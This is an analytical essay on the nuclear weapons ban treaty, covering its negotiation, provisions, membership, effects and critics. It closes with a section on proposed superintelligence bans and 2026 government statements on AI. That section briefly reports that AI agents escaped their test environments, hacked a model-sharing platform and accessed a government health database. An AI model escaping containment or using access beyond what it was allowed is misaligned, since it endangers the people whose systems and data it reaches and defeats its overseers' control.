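That promise is in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while every other member gives up the right to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits the members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which, Williams notes, reduced the non-nuclear states' leverage.

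The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. It could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. Ban supporters later spoke of a "legal gap" because treaties prohibited biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear weapons.

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan and for the first time expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Switzerland and the ICRC had lobbied for this wording, and France and other nuclear powers accepted it only after many objections.

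Norway began organising a separate humanitarian initiative in 2011, when it saw no progress on the plan. Williams thinks Norway moved far too soon. American officials pointed to New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, and to work among the five recognised nuclear powers on a common reporting form and a glossary of nuclear terms. South Africa and Austria did not consider a glossary to be disarmament.

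The 2015 review failed when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a deadline for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Many ban supporters said they would have rejected the draft anyway because its disarmament language was too weak. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over a passage about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The 2026 review was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

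### The conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. As a NATO member, it insisted that the meeting was about facts, not a treaty. It concluded from the discussion that the world could not cope with the humanitarian disaster after a nuclear explosion, that the immediate and long-term effects were well known, and that those effects would cross borders.

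No one had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the organisers relied on testimony from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and from people who had lived near test sites. Sue Coleman-Haseldine told the Vienna conference about the "black mist" that Aboriginal Australians remembered from a nuclear test, and about the deaths and blindness they blamed on it.

Mexico hosted the second conference, attended by 148 states, in Nayarit in February 2014. Its chair, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, ended it by calling for a "legally binding instrument". The call surprised even Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who would run the next conference, and went further than several participants wanted. Germany had told the conference that the comparison with landmines was unconvincing, because mines had "never played a central role in the international system". It warned that going ahead without the nuclear powers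 might antagonise them.

Austria hosted the third conference in Vienna on 8 and 9 December 2014, and 158 states attended. The United States took part for the first time and made a poor impression by delivering its national statement right after victims of nuclear testing had testified. The American ambassador, Adam Scheinman, attributed this to a miscommunication. Austria ended the meeting with a pledge to "fill the legal gap", which 114 countries signed.

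Support for the humanitarian argument had grown quickly. Sixteen countries backed the first joint statement on it in May 2012, 155 backed another in October 2014, and 159 backed one in 2015. But governments could back these statements without supporting a ban, and only 123 states voted in 2016 to negotiate one.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of NGOs founded in Melbourne in 2007, did much to turn the discussion of consequences into a campaign for a treaty. Norway made ICAN the official NGO partner for the Oslo conference and was its main funder until the right-wing coalition that took power after the 2013 election ended the support. Kmentt credits ICAN with pressing for the Vienna conference to lead to a ban. Another activist group, Wildfire, embarrassed American allies by calling them "weasel states" and bringing a mechanical weasel to a UN meeting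 in 2016.

### The General Assembly vote and the negotiations

Supporters next took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where they could avoid the consensus rule. In late 2015 the Assembly voted 138 to 12, with 34 abstentions, to set up a working group on legal measures for nuclear disarmament. American diplomats had wanted such a group to work by consensus, but this one could decide by majority. The group met three times in 2016. Brazil proposed prohibiting the weapons first and working out elimination and verification later, and the treaty followed this approach. Australia led the opposition within the group. Like other American allies, it preferred gradual steps, called "building blocks," and wanted the nuclear powers to have a larger role.

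In October 2016 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban. The full Assembly confirmed the decision in December. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the talks in New York, which ran from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017. About 100 NGOs took part, far fewer than in the landmine campaign. Their representatives could make statements and work with delegates on the floor.

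The conference adopted the treaty on its last day by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The vote against came from the Netherlands, whose parliament had made the government attend under pressure from campaigners and a petition with 40,000 signatures. The government rejected the text as incompatible with its NATO obligations.

The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2017. Honduras deposited the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020, and it entered into force 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

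### Two accounts of the nuclear powers' absence

India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but do not belong to the NPT, attended the Oslo conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain later sent delegations to the Vienna conference. Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, writes that the nuclear-weapon states boycotted the discussions of humanitarian consequences, the working group and the negotiations, which overstates their absence from the conferences.

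Williams interviewed officials from the Obama and first Trump administrations, and all of them rejected the word "boycott". Some said that "nobody cared enough" to organise one. In their account, the United States skipped the Oslo conference mainly because it could not tell what the meeting was for. It then offered to send an expert on responding to nuclear incidents to the Nayarit conference, but Mexico published the agenda without agreeing to this. The United States attended the Vienna conference after Austrian officials assured it that the meeting was about facts, but the meeting ended with a pledge that pointed towards a ban. When an official on Obama's National Security Council asked a leader of the ban movement what more the United States could do, the leader replied, "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more." Williams concludes that the organisers shut the nuclear powers out on purpose.

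Some of Williams's evidence, however, suggests that the five recognised powers did coordinate, even if this influenced Washington less than the dispute over the agenda did. The five issued a joint statement explaining why they would not go to Oslo. British emails released under a freedom of information request suggested that the government had planned to attend but changed its mind to preserve unity among the five. Before Nayarit, some of the five, particularly Russia, were "outraged" that the United States might go.

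Every UN member could attend the 2017 talks, so "exclusion" is a poor description of them too. American officials told Williams that they never seriously discussed attending. Kmentt has written that the non-nuclear states felt able to create a clear legal norm without the nuclear powers and against their strong opposition. Both sides seem to have accepted the absence readily, since the organisers could move faster and the nuclear powers did not have to lend the talks legitimacy.

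The United States cared much more about its allies. Tom Countryman, a former State Department official, told Williams that success meant keeping allies out of the negotiations and then out of the treaty. In October 2016 Washington sent NATO governments a paper that "strongly" encouraged them to vote against opening talks and urged them not to take part. Only the Netherlands took part. Keeping allies away worked better for Washington than bargaining over the landmine ban had in 1997, when most of them signed without the United States.

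Some American officials still wanted to talk to the ban's supporters. Christopher Ford, who worked on nuclear policy in the first Trump administration, argued that ignoring them meant "ceding intellectual terrain". In 2019 he launched a forum on the security conditions for disarmament, and 42 countries attended its first full meeting.

### What the treaty prohibits

The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the treaty's 20 articles. Under Article 1, parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, receive, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not help, encourage or induce anyone to do any of these things, accept such help themselves, or let another state station or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory.

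| | Landmine convention | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening to use the weapon | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Hosting another state's weapons | Not mentioned separately | Prohibited |
| Ratifications needed to take effect | 40 | 50 |
| Time from opening for signature to entry into force | 15 months | 40 months |
| Notice for withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months |
| Withdrawal during a war | Party stays bound until it ends | Party stays bound until it ends |
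| Reservations | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Weapons destroyed by parties under the treaty | More than 55 million | None |

The last row shows the largest difference between the two treaties. No party to the nuclear ban has given up a nuclear weapon because of it. South Africa, a party since 2019, once had a small arsenal but dismantled it decades before the treaty existed. For most other parties, the ban repeats a promise they had already made under the NPT, although its prohibitions on threats, assistance and hosting go further.

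These prohibitions matter most to states under extended deterrence, which a nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend with its nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate. The treaty forbids its parties to make such a threat, and a party that asked an ally to make one would arguably be encouraging a banned act. The treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention, which protects military cooperation with states that have not joined that convention.

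Supporters disagree about what a NATO member would have to do to join. ICAN has suggested that the alliance's nuclear policy could change over time, as it has before. The researcher Kjølv Egeland argued that a member would only need to distance itself from alliance statements endorsing the use of nuclear weapons. Williams thinks a member would probably have to leave NATO if the other allies refused to change their policy, because nuclear deterrence is so central to the alliance's planning. The treaty does not mention alliances, so belonging to one is not a breach in itself, but joint nuclear planning would be hard to reconcile with the rule on assistance.

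Opponents also fear that the ban will damage the NPT. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, they see it as divisive and think it could deepen existing splits. Supporters answer that the ban helps carry out Article VI of the NPT. The ban preserves its parties' duties under earlier agreements only where they are "consistent with the Treaty", which critics can read as ranking the NPT below the ban.

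### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Each new party has 30 days to declare whether it has nuclear weapons, whether it used to have them, and whether any foreign ones are on its territory. Its next obligations depend on what it declares.

A state without nuclear weapons must keep whatever safeguards it already accepts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. If it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, it must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. Critics wanted the treaty to also require the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider powers. According to Kmentt, several states at the negotiations, including Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela, objected because they had not adopted the protocol.

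A nuclear-armed state could join in one of two ways:

- It could destroy its weapons first. It would then cooperate with an international authority that checks whether it has irreversibly ended its programme. This rule applies to any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty.
- It could join first and destroy its weapons afterwards. It would have to take them off operational status immediately and submit a plan for eliminating them within 60 days. The parties would have to approve the plan, and at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, they set a limit of ten years for destruction.

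In either case, the state would also have to accept safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The treaty therefore requires more of a former nuclear power than of a state that never had the weapons. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons could also join, but it would have to have them removed promptly.

The treaty does not specify which authority would check the destruction of weapons, or how. If a nuclear-armed state joined before the parties had chosen an authority, the UN secretary-general would have to call a special meeting. The treaty also does not explain how inspectors could confirm that a warhead was real and that its owner had dismantled it, without the inspectors learning how to build one. The negotiators had little expert help because the nuclear powers and the IAEA stayed away. Kmentt says that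 opposition from those powers had "intimidated" the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano.

Williams takes these gaps as a sign that supporters cared more about getting a treaty than about its details. This is partly right, since Fihn later wrote that ICAN had wanted a treaty that made pariahs of nuclear-armed states more than it had wanted "an instrument of surveillance and sanction". But no verification plan written in 2017 could have bound states that stayed out of the negotiations, and any real plan would depend on the size and type of the arsenal. The negotiators took South Africa as their model, which had had ten weapons at most, and dismantling thousands would be a very different task. The parties have since set up a scientific advisory group to work on verification.

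### Help for victims

Under Article 6, each party must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. The duty to help victims therefore falls on the country where they live, even if another state exploded the bomb. Kazakhstan, for example, must help people living there who were harmed by Soviet nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk.

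Article 7 requires parties that are able to do so to help countries affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. Any party that has used or tested these weapons has a responsibility to assist the countries affected, but the states that carried out the tests have not joined the treaty.

### Membership and the 2026 Review Conference

The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first Review Conference opened on 30 November 2026. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* reports that together these are just over half of the world's 197 states, and counts 71 per cent of states as supporters. Parties include Indonesia, Nigeria, Mexico, Vietnam and South Africa. Brazil signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it by March 2026. Only five parties were European at that time: Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See.

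New members are joining more slowly. Nine states ratified or acceded in 2022, but only one did in 2023, four in 2024, one in 2025 and one in 2026 up to the conference. In a norm cascade, membership should grow faster as more states join, but growth has slowed since membership passed a third of the world's states in 2022.

The treaty's review conference met in New York until 4 December under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa. New START had expired in February, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026), a message from ICAN's executive director, reports that more countries took part than in any earlier meeting of the parties. They also agreed on a plan to recruit new members.

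Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Consensus is much easier among states that have all rejected the weapon than in the NPT. The declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also calls on all other states to join the treaty and promises dialogue with them.

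The parties' most practical decision was to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Participation is voluntary, and the parties put off creating a trust fund to pay for longer-term assistance. For now, affected countries have to rely on their own budgets and whatever other parties choose to give.

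## What the nuclear weapons ban has and has not changed

In 2021, the year the nuclear ban entered into force, two of its supporters, Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Beatrice Fihn of ICAN, predicted that within a few years the parties would begin to carry out duties such as helping victims, and organisations in non-party states would start to follow the new norm. Within a decade, they expected governments outside the treaty, including nuclear-armed ones, to engage with it and bring their weapons policies closer to it. They expected those governments to join eventually. Williams takes three measures of success from these predictions: implementation, adherence to the norm, and membership.

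### How the parties have carried out the treaty

The parties have been slow with routine work. They had planned to agree on guidelines for national reports by their second meeting, in 2023, but Williams found that they were still struggling to do so in late 2025, when only half had submitted reports. Their scientific advisory group had mostly restated the treaty's language on verification and sketched a flexible framework based on cooperation and openness. The group can hardly do more while no party has a warhead to inspect. The missing reports are harder to excuse, because a state can describe what it is doing for victims without having nuclear weapons.

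Kazakhstan is the most awkward case. It suffered from Soviet nuclear tests, and one of its diplomats presided over the parties' third meeting in 2025. But it hosts the Sary-Shagan range, where Russia tested a missile capable of carrying a nuclear warhead in 2023. The treaty forbids parties to help anyone develop nuclear weapons. The Kazakh government replied that the test involved no nuclear weapon or explosive device. The treaty's text partly supports this reply, since it bans nuclear explosives and does not mention missiles, but one could argue that a missile built for a nuclear warhead is part of the weapon.

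Palau is a related case, because it belongs to the treaty but the American nuclear arsenal may still protect it. Under the Compact of Free Association, the United States is responsible for Palau's defence and can station forces there. The compact bars the United States from using, testing or storing nuclear weapons in Palau, but it lets nuclear-capable ships and aircraft operate there. Williams notes that the treaty's parties have largely stayed silent about such cases, which could weaken the norm they want to build. A government outside the treaty has less reason to take its rules on assistance seriously if members do not question one another about them.

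### Arsenals since 2017

Williams suggests that if a norm against possessing nuclear weapons were taking hold, arsenals might shrink or governments might rely on them less. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The decline came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, so it doesn't show that such a norm is taking hold. China's arsenal more than doubled over the same period, from about 270 warheads to about 600.

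Perkovich's *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that every nuclear-armed state was already modernizing its forces when the ban was being negotiated. Spending has risen steeply since. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the treaty's review conference, credits the ban with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing. But it concedes that the ban "has not put adequate pressure" on nuclear-armed states to disarm. This concession is more credible because the association sympathizes with the treaty's aims.

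The ban did not cause this build-up, which owes much more to rivalry among the United States, Russia and China. It would also be unfair to expect a treaty that took effect in 2021 to have stopped it. But the build-up and these governments' public statements are evidence against the claim that stigma is already restraining them. Presidents Biden and Macron seemed unembarrassed to defend deterrence in public. They jointly dismissed the treaty in 2022 as out of step with the security environment, and in March 2025 Macron said France was open to discussing how its nuclear weapons might protect other European countries.

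Some scholars expected the treaty to have a less direct effect. Tom Sauer and Mathias Reveraert argued in 2018 that it could stigmatize nuclear weapons and so reopen debate about them in nuclear-armed states and their allies. Tobias Vestner's *Treaty Law to Signal to Outsiders* (2022) analyses the ban as a message from its members to states that have not joined. That purpose helps explain why governments negotiated a treaty that mostly repeats their promises under the NPT. But a signal is more convincing when the sender gives something up to send it. Members gave up little by joining the ban, so the nuclear powers learned little about how much those states would sacrifice for disarmament.

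Williams finds some evidence that the norm has deepened among the treaty's members but little that it has spread. She concludes that supporters carried out their strategy fairly successfully, changing how many governments discussed nuclear weapons and writing the new view into law, but that this has not produced disarmament.

### Investors

ICAN and its partners have also tried to cut off money to companies that make nuclear weapons. They had an early success with ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, which had sold its holdings in such companies by 2019. According to ICAN, banks, pension funds and investment firms put $748 billion into these companies between 2017 and 2019.

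The total overstates how much went to nuclear weapons because it includes investment in large aerospace firms that also make airliners, satellites and conventional weapons. It covers a period before the treaty took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for judging the ban's effect. It still shows how much money campaigners would have to move. When a fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, so the company loses nothing directly unless enough investors sell to make its borrowing more expensive.

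Divestment is likely to work less well against nuclear weapons than against cluster munitions. A company like Hanwha could give up cluster munitions and keep the rest of its business, and its government could do without them. Nuclear weapons programmes are long-term government projects, and a government that considers them essential can pay whatever its contractors need. In Russia and China, the state owns the main producers, so private investors have almost no influence over them. An investor's decision to exclude nuclear weapons producers is good evidence that the investor or its customers disapprove of the weapons, but there is no sign that divestment has made any arsenal smaller.

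### Allies that attended and then stayed away

Several American allies initially showed interest in the treaty without joining it. Germany, Norway and the Netherlands sent observers to the parties' first meeting in June 2022, as did Finland and Sweden, which had applied to join NATO a month earlier. Germany told the meeting that it could not join the treaty because membership would "collide" with its place in a nuclear alliance.

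That interest has since declined. Kuramitsu (2025), in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*, reports that Belgium, Germany and Norway observed two meetings but skipped the third, in March 2025. Albania was the only NATO member to attend, and it left after the first day. A NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the allies had decided to stay away after consulting one another. Japan did not send an observer either, although the government faced strong pressure at home to do so and Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of atomic bomb survivors, had won the Nobel Peace Prize a few months earlier.

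Observing a meeting commits a government to nothing, so allies that will not do even that are unlikely to join soon. The change also goes against Sanders-Zakre and Fihn's prediction that outside states would engage more with the treaty over time.

Sweden and Switzerland are more discouraging examples for the ban's supporters, since neither belonged to NATO in 2017 and both had backed the humanitarian initiative. A Swedish government inquiry advised against joining the ban in 2019, partly because doing so would rule out joining NATO later. ICAN said the inquiry had misunderstood the treaty. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. The Swiss parliament instructed its government to join the ban, but the government has repeatedly refused, citing worsening security and a wish to concentrate on the NPT.

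A military alliance with the United States does not always prevent a state from joining the ban. Ellison's *At cross purposes* points to New Zealand and the Philippines, which both support the ban and cooperate with the United States on defence. The Philippines is the stronger example because it has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, whereas the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in 1986 after New Zealand refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Neither country takes part in nuclear planning as NATO members do, so their experience does not show that a NATO member could join as easily.

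A commentary from the European Leadership Network cites American lobbying as evidence that the treaty matters, since the United States pressed its allies in 2016 to stay out of the negotiations. American officials thought the treaty could do harm by dividing NATO. Their lobbying is therefore good evidence that the ban could restrict an ally that joined it, but weak evidence that it affects allies that stay out.

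### What surveys show about public support

Supporters hope that voters will eventually push these governments towards the treaty. In August 2019, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog ran parallel experiments in Japan and the United States to test how firm public support is.

*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, chosen to match the population by age, gender and prefecture. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. In the control group of 260, 75 per cent then said Japan should join, 17.7 per cent said it should not, and the rest were undecided. Support was at least 65 per cent in every demographic group, and was 72 per cent among Liberal Democratic Party voters, although the party's government opposed joining.

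The other respondents first read one of four messages against joining. Three were based on statements by the Japanese government: that the treaty might undermine American nuclear protection, that it could not verify disarmament, and that it might damage the norms of the NPT. The fourth was an invented claim that 74 per cent of people who had answered earlier questions as the respondent did opposed the treaty. None changed support by a statistically significant amount, and it stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in all five groups. With roughly 260 people in each group, the margin of error on each comparison is about seven percentage points, so the experiment rules out only large shifts.

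Americans were much easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons surveyed 1,219 of them with a similar design in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and Nuclear Ban Treaty*. About 65 per cent of those who read no counter-argument supported joining. The table shows how much lower support was among people who read each message. Its figures come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), which reproduced the results from the original data.

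| Message | Main point | Change in American support |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points |
| Security | The United States needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points |
| Group | People like the respondent oppose the treaty | −10.4 points |
| Norms | The treaty could undermine the NPT | −8.4 points |

Either of the two strongest messages alone reduced support for the treaty from a clear majority to slightly less than half. Republicans responded most to the security argument and Democrats to the institutional one. But the messages hardly changed what people thought of nuclear weapons in general, so respondents could still want to eliminate the weapons while doubting that this treaty was the way to do it.

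The experiments probably overstate how much a government could move opinion in practice, because respondents heard only one side and campaigners would normally answer. The Japanese survey may also have overstated support, because its fieldwork began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when the subject was in the news. A separate poll that year by the Japanese broadcaster NHK found support of 65.9 per cent, nine points lower but still a large majority.

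Both experiments are also now old. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) wondered whether they would get the same results after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats. There is reason to doubt that they would. Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025) reports that a large majority of Germans were sceptical of the American nuclear weapons in their country until the invasion, and that opinion later moved towards a European deterrent. In a 2024 poll, 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to develop its own nuclear weapons. USALI's *Talking Points* reports that threats from China, North Korea and Russia have made national security the Japanese government's top priority, while American behaviour has raised doubts about Washington's promise to defend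 Japan.

Support for the ban may also mean less than it appears to. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports that many of the 27,250 people surveyed in 24 countries favour both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. It also cites an earlier study in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans would have backed a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Someone can want a world without nuclear weapons and still want their own country to keep them until others disarm. So even if 75 per cent of voters support the treaty, a politician can't assume they would accept losing an ally's protection.

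The Japanese government does not seem to fear losing votes over the issue. Baron and his colleagues expected future leaders to have to respond to public opinion, perhaps by sending a delegation to the first meeting of the parties. Japan sent no one to that meeting, or to the third, even after the Nobel Prize.

### Whether the ban puts pressure only on democracies

Perkovich warned in May 2017, before negotiators had finished the text, that the ban could divide democratic allies and weaken their ability to deter governments less constrained by public opinion. ICAN's reach supports part of this concern. According to Williams, the campaign has 86 partner organisations in the United States, 57 in France and 31 in Britain, but only two in China and one in Russia. Russian and Chinese citizens have little chance to pressure their governments over nuclear weapons, and outside campaigners can do little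 to change that.

Williams adds that the treaty's supporters often treat all nuclear-armed states alike, putting Russian nuclear threats and China's rapid expansion on the same level as the United States' plan to modernize its arsenal without enlarging it. The criticism is partly fair. In a joint statement at the 2022 NPT review, the treaty's supporters deplored nuclear threats without naming Russia. But they did not ignore Russia altogether. The chair's summary of a humanitarian conference in Vienna that June cited the invasion of Ukraine as evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners to start wars.

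The German political scientists Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich also criticised the pressure on allies. They credited small states and civil society with showing that they could achieve something in nuclear policy despite having little power, but thought the satisfaction of doing so sometimes led campaigners to go too far. They called some of the campaigners' methods "frantic intimidation campaigns".

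Kmentt answers that one would expect change to begin in open societies. The Norwegian researcher Kjølv Egeland suggests that public pressure could make democratic governments more willing to negotiate with the other nuclear powers, instead of leading them to disarm alone. Kmentt also argues that states without nuclear protection have security interests at stake. They could suffer fallout or famine from a nuclear war between other countries, so their wish to see nuclear weapons abolished is a security concern as well as a humanitarian one.

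The danger that critics describe has not materialised so far. No nuclear-armed democracy has disarmed and no NATO member has joined the ban. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its warheads from 225 to 260. The critics' objection is about what would happen if the treaty began to succeed only in democracies, and it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the treaty has no effect. But it would become serious if a large European political party promised that its country would join while Russia kept its arsenal. Egeland's answer would then depend on whether Moscow was willing to give anything in return, and its recent conduct gives little reason to think it would be.

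### Whether the ban could bind states that reject it

Some supporters hope that the prohibition will become customary international law and bind every state. Two American lawyers, Mallory Stewart and Newell Highsmith, argued in 2018 that this could happen only if all states chose not to possess nuclear weapons because they believed the law required it. Williams largely accepts their argument. In practice, the nuclear powers keep these weapons for deterrence, and the NPT assumes that five states have them.

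Requiring all states to agree is too strict, because customary international law needs only general practice. But international courts give particular weight to the practice of the states a rule affects most, and a rule on possessing nuclear weapons would most affect the states that have them. Müller and Wunderlich add that the states outside the treaty contain about half of the world's population.

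Even if a customary rule did emerge, the United States, Britain and France could claim the usual exemption for states that objected from the start. On the day the treaty was adopted, all three announced that they would never join it and would not accept that it contributed to customary law.

Supporters might get around this by building a "peremptory norm" against nuclear weapons, a goal they stated in their 2022 statement to the NPT review. Such a norm is so fundamental that no state may depart from it, even one that objected early. The bans on slavery and genocide are examples. But a peremptory norm must be accepted by the international community of states as a whole, which means a very large majority. It is hard to see how the ban could meet that standard when nine states possess nuclear weapons and dozens more rely on an ally's.

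The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer has called the ban a "forever-emerging norm", largely for this reason. Kmentt replies that legal arguments can influence nuclear policy even if they do not establish a binding rule. That is possible in principle, since a government may avoid an action that its own lawyers or allies find hard to defend. Williams sees no evidence of such influence so far, and warns that asking the International Court of Justice for another opinion could backfire if the judges declined to find a prohibition.

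### Whether the ban has weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Critics have long said the ban would divide NPT members and make it harder for them to cooperate. The NPT is certainly in trouble. Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who presided over its 2026 review conference, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

The ban was not a major cause of that failure. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the deadlock mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed over issues other than the ban.

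The final draft at the 2026 review conference mentioned the ban. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said afterwards that the United States had been ready to accept that draft. If the United States could accept a text that acknowledged the ban, the ban did not prevent agreement.

The same draft shows how little the ban had helped its supporters inside the NPT. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The final version also lacked earlier language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of the expansion of arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. The United States tried to delete language supporting a ban on nuclear tests, but states without nuclear weapons kept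 it in because most NPT members, including many American allies, backed it.

The charge of polarization has more merit. Campaigners insulted governments whose support they would eventually need, and Williams reports that a few supporters now want states to leave the NPT because the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm. No party to the ban has left the NPT, and the parties officially still consider it the cornerstone of disarmament. A more plausible danger, which Perkovich described in 2017, is that states frustrated by the lack of disarmament may refuse to accept stronger inspections or other new rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

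It is hard to tell how much of this frustration the ban caused and how much it only reflects. Governments began the humanitarian initiative because they were already dissatisfied, and the nuclear powers have since given them more reasons to be. Even if the ban had never been negotiated, the same two conferences would probably have failed over the Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022 and Iran in 2026.

### Whether nine years is long enough to judge

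Supporters can reasonably say that it is too early to call the ban a failure. States adopted it nine years ago, but it has been in force for less than six, and other norms took much longer to spread. France and China, for example, did not join the NPT until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. But the NPT let them keep their nuclear weapons, which the ban would require them to give up.

The predictions by Sanders-Zakre and Fihn provide a fairer timetable for judging the treaty. What they expected in the first few years has partly happened. The parties have begun to organise help for victims, and some investors have turned away from nuclear weapons companies. Their prediction that nuclear-armed states would adjust their policies cannot be tested until about 2031. The signs so far are poor, with arsenals growing, fewer allies willing to observe meetings and hardly any new members joining.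 These trends could reverse if relations between the nuclear powers improved, or if a nuclear accident or attack changed public opinion, but it would then be hard to tell how much the treaty had contributed.

Within three years of the landmine convention's adoption, every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed it. No NATO member has signed the nuclear ban in the nine years since its adoption, so time alone also does not explain the difference between the two treaties. Britain and France could give up mines and still rely on the rest of their forces and on NATO. The nuclear ban would require them to give up the weapons they base their security on, and their allies to renounce the protection those weapons provide.

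## Superintelligence agreements proposed to states that do not build it

No government appears to have publicly backed a treaty banning superintelligence. In autumn 2026, many leaders of non-developer states warned that AI was becoming dangerous, but they asked for testing, incident reports and new institutions. Campaigners and researchers have called for a ban, and some have drafted agreements for governments to adopt.

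### What governments asked for in 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. Incidents that summer had made the risks more concrete. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

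Two days before that, Finland and Norway had published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

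Nothing in the statement would stop a company from building a more powerful system. The idea of convening states at a threshold comes closest, since those governments might decide to halt development, but the signatories did not say what the meeting should do.

Singapore signed. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards instead, and President Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common legal framework. A framework convention, like the one on climate change, starts with principles and institutions and leaves specific limits for later, so states could in principle add a prohibition. But climate negotiators decide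 nearly everything by consensus, and an AI convention that copied this would let the major powers block strong rules, as they have in the CCW.

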